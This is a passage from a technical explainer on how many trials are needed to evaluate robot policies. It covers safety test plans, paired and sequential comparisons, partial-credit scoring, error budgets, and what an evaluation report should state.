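All five plans give the same protection against a robot with a crash probability of 1%, but they differ in how often a good robot fails. A robot that crashes in 0.2% of missions is five times as safe as required, yet it fails the smallest plan, which uses 299 trajectories, 45% of the time. If a failed test means months of unnecessary retraining, the plan with 913 trajectories may take much less time overall.

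The engineer has to choose the plan before running the first trajectory. Someone who starts with the smallest plan and switches to 473 trajectories after a crash has a 7.6% chance of approving a robot with a crash probability of 1%. If they are also willing to extend the test to 628 trajectories after a second crash, the chance rises to 9.3%.

Reijsbergen and colleagues give an approximate formula for the sample size. Let p₀ be the required success probability and p₁ a higher one at which the robot should usually pass. Then

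n = [z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α and z_β depend on the allowed chances of wrongly approving a robot at p₀ and of failing to approve one at p₁. Both are 1.645 if each chance is 5%. For p₀ = 0.99 and p₁ = 0.998, the formula gives about 880 trajectories, close to the exact plan of 913. For p₁ = 0.995, it gives about 3,100. The number of trajectories depends heavily on how far the robot exceeds the requirement, which the engineer can only guess beforehand.

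### Comparing two policies

Often the decision is which of two policies to use. If policy A succeeds in 95% of missions and policy B in 97%, both estimates have sampling error, and the variances add up. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% power at a 5% significance level,

trajectories per policy = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500

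With 300 trajectories per policy, the power is only about 24%, and A, the worse policy, comes out ahead about 9% of the time. Any comparison that detects the true difference of 2 points also exaggerates it, because at this sample size the observed difference has to be roughly 3 points to be significant.

Running both policies in the same situations can reduce the number considerably. Missions in which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which policy is better, so only the others matter. Let b be the share of situations in which only B succeeds and c the share in which only A does. The number of pairs for 80% power is then about

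[1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

The difference b − c is 2 points whatever the design, but b + c shrinks if the policies fail in the same situations.

| Only B succeeds | Only A succeeds | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.85% (unrelated failures) | 2.85% | 1,500 |
| 3% | 1% | 780 |
| 2% | 0% | 390 |

In a simulator, the engineer gives both policies the same maze, starting position and random seed. A shared seed doesn't keep the runs comparable if all random events draw from one sequence of numbers. Once one policy takes a longer route, its sensor noise may use numbers that determined an obstacle's movement in the other run. Giving each source of randomness its own sequence, indexed by time step, keeps the runs comparable for longer. On a real robot, the engineer can reproduce the starting arrangement but not the noise, so pairing the runs usually reduces the number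 needed by less.

The analysis has to use the pairs as well. Suppose that in 780 pairs, only B succeeds in 23 and only A succeeds in 8. If the policies were equally good, these 31 pairs would split at least this unevenly about 1% of the time. An analyst who ignores the pairing and compares B's 756 successes with A's 741 gets about 5%.

### Robot comparisons with few trials

Robotics researchers rarely have 390 trials, let alone 1,500. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number at 10 to 60. Their method, STEP, is a sequential test with a maximum number of trials set in advance. It limits the chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better. Within that limit, it is designed to minimise the expected number of trials plus a constant times the chance of missing a real improvement. The constant is the number of trials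 the researcher would run to avoid a miss.

Sequential tests need far fewer trials when the difference between policies is large. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and the tests needed only 17 to 23 trials per policy to detect the difference. The 50 trials used five starting arrangements ten times each, so the conclusion applies only to those five arrangements.

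Small differences still take many trials to detect. In 100 trials each, the robot models Octo and OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, and none of the tests reached a decision. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if those were the true rates, a confident decision would require about 500 trials. The formula above gives 490 per policy. Over three simulated tasks, STEP used 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential tests, though each of those needed slightly fewer trials than STEP on one task.

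More informative scores can reduce the number of trials needed by more than a better test can. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for completed subtasks and applies the betting method to the difference between two policies' scores. After each pair of trials, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + ξ × (new score − old score), where the stake ξ is between 0 and 1. The method declares the new policy better when one dollar has grown to 20.

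On five simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 trials, STEP used 1,280 trials scored only as success or failure, while the new method used 598 scored with partial credit. On real robots, with a budget of 500 trials, STEP used 376 and the new method used 286. An older betting method with partial credit needed about as many trials as the new method (604 in simulation and 260 on real robots), so most of the reduction comes from using partial credit.

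Partial credit, however, changes what the sample estimates. A policy that always stops 80% of the way through a task scores higher on average than one that finishes 70% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. If only finished tasks are useful, the second policy is better.

Ranking four policies requires six pairwise comparisons, and ranking ten requires 45. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reuses the allowed error of decided pairs for undecided ones, and reports up to 50% fewer real trials than existing methods with guarantees. It can use simulated results to guess which pairs will be easy to separate. If the simulator is wrong, the ranking may take longer, but the limit on the chance of a wrong ranking still holds. A biased simulator is therefore safer to use this way than for estimating the success rate.

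### An error budget

Before sampling more trajectories, an engineer should check how much of the total error the extra trajectories could remove. An error budget lists the typical size of each error and adds up the squares, assuming that the errors are unrelated. This invented example uses 300 simulated trajectories, ten in each of 30 mazes, with a success rate near 90% and an intraclass correlation of 0.2.

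| Source of error | Typical size (points) | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs in the same maze | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Choice of mazes | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Difference between simulator and reality | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Scoring mistakes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.9 | 34.4 |

The first two numbers follow from the sample. The other two are the engineer's judgement of how large the bias might be, perhaps from earlier comparisons with real robots. The engineer now has several options:

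- Recording 2,700 more trajectories in the same mazes reduces the total error from 5.9 to 5.7 points, and an unlimited number would hardly do better.
- Having people correct all the scores reduces it to 5.8.
- Spreading the 300 trajectories over 120 mazes reduces it to 5.5.
- Running 100 real trials, each paired with a simulated one, reduces it to 4.0. This assumes that the difference between paired scores has a standard deviation of 25 points, so that 100 pairs measure the simulator's bias to within about 2.5 points.

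Real trials are clearly the best choice unless they cost far more than the alternatives. After those trials, the simulator and the choice of mazes contribute about equally, and adding new mazes becomes more worthwhile. If the simulator were more accurate, the order of priority could be different from the start. Improving the scoring would come first if the judge mislabelled one trajectory in ten.

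*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) shows the same trade-off in an experiment on predicting a policy's future rewards. The experiment used a simulated humanoid with normal physics as the real system and a version with altered gravity as the imperfect simulator. When real data were scarce, a mixture containing mostly simulated data gave smaller errors than real data alone. As the real data increased, the mixture's error levelled off above the error from real data alone.

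Whether a sample is large enough also depends on the threshold. If the estimate is 93% and the requirement is 90%, even an error of 4 points is too large to tell whether the requirement is met. The original error of 5.9 points would be small enough for a requirement of 70%, so the engineer could stop sampling.

### What a report should state

A reader can make these calculations only if the report contains the necessary facts. The table lists them and applies them to the robot study.

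| What the reader needs | What Dong and colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| The decision and its threshold | None, since they study trends during training and across noise levels |
| An exact definition of each property | Formulas in temporal logic |
| How the sample size was chosen | By eye, from estimates for up to 500 trajectories |
| Counts of crashes, critical situations and moves out of each risk level | No counts in the article, but public code and data |
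| An interval and the method behind it | No interval |
| The number of policies and environments | One well-trained policy for the noise experiments |
| The source of the trajectories | A simulator and a physical robot, without a count for each |
| The treatment of unfinished runs | During training, a run also ends if the robot is stuck for over 1,000 steps |

The most important missing figures are the number of crashes and the number of critical trajectories. If none of the 300 trajectories crashed, they would pass a planned test of 99% safety at 95% confidence, but with one crash they would fail it. The robustness estimate could be based on 150 critical trajectories or on five.

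With 300 trajectories at each noise level, a comparison between two levels has 80% power to detect a fall in safety from 90% to about 82%. It has much less power to detect small differences between neighbouring levels.

An adequate report can fit in a few sentences, as in this example with invented numbers: "We fixed the sample at 300 simulated trajectories of one trained policy, each in a new random maze. The robot reached a critical situation in 40, recovered in 28 and crashed in 12. Every run finished. Safety is 96% (exact 95% interval 93.1% to 97.9%) and robustness is 70% (53% to 83%). We have not compared the simulator with a real robot." A reader can accept the policy if they require 90% safety in this simulator, and reject it if they require 99%.
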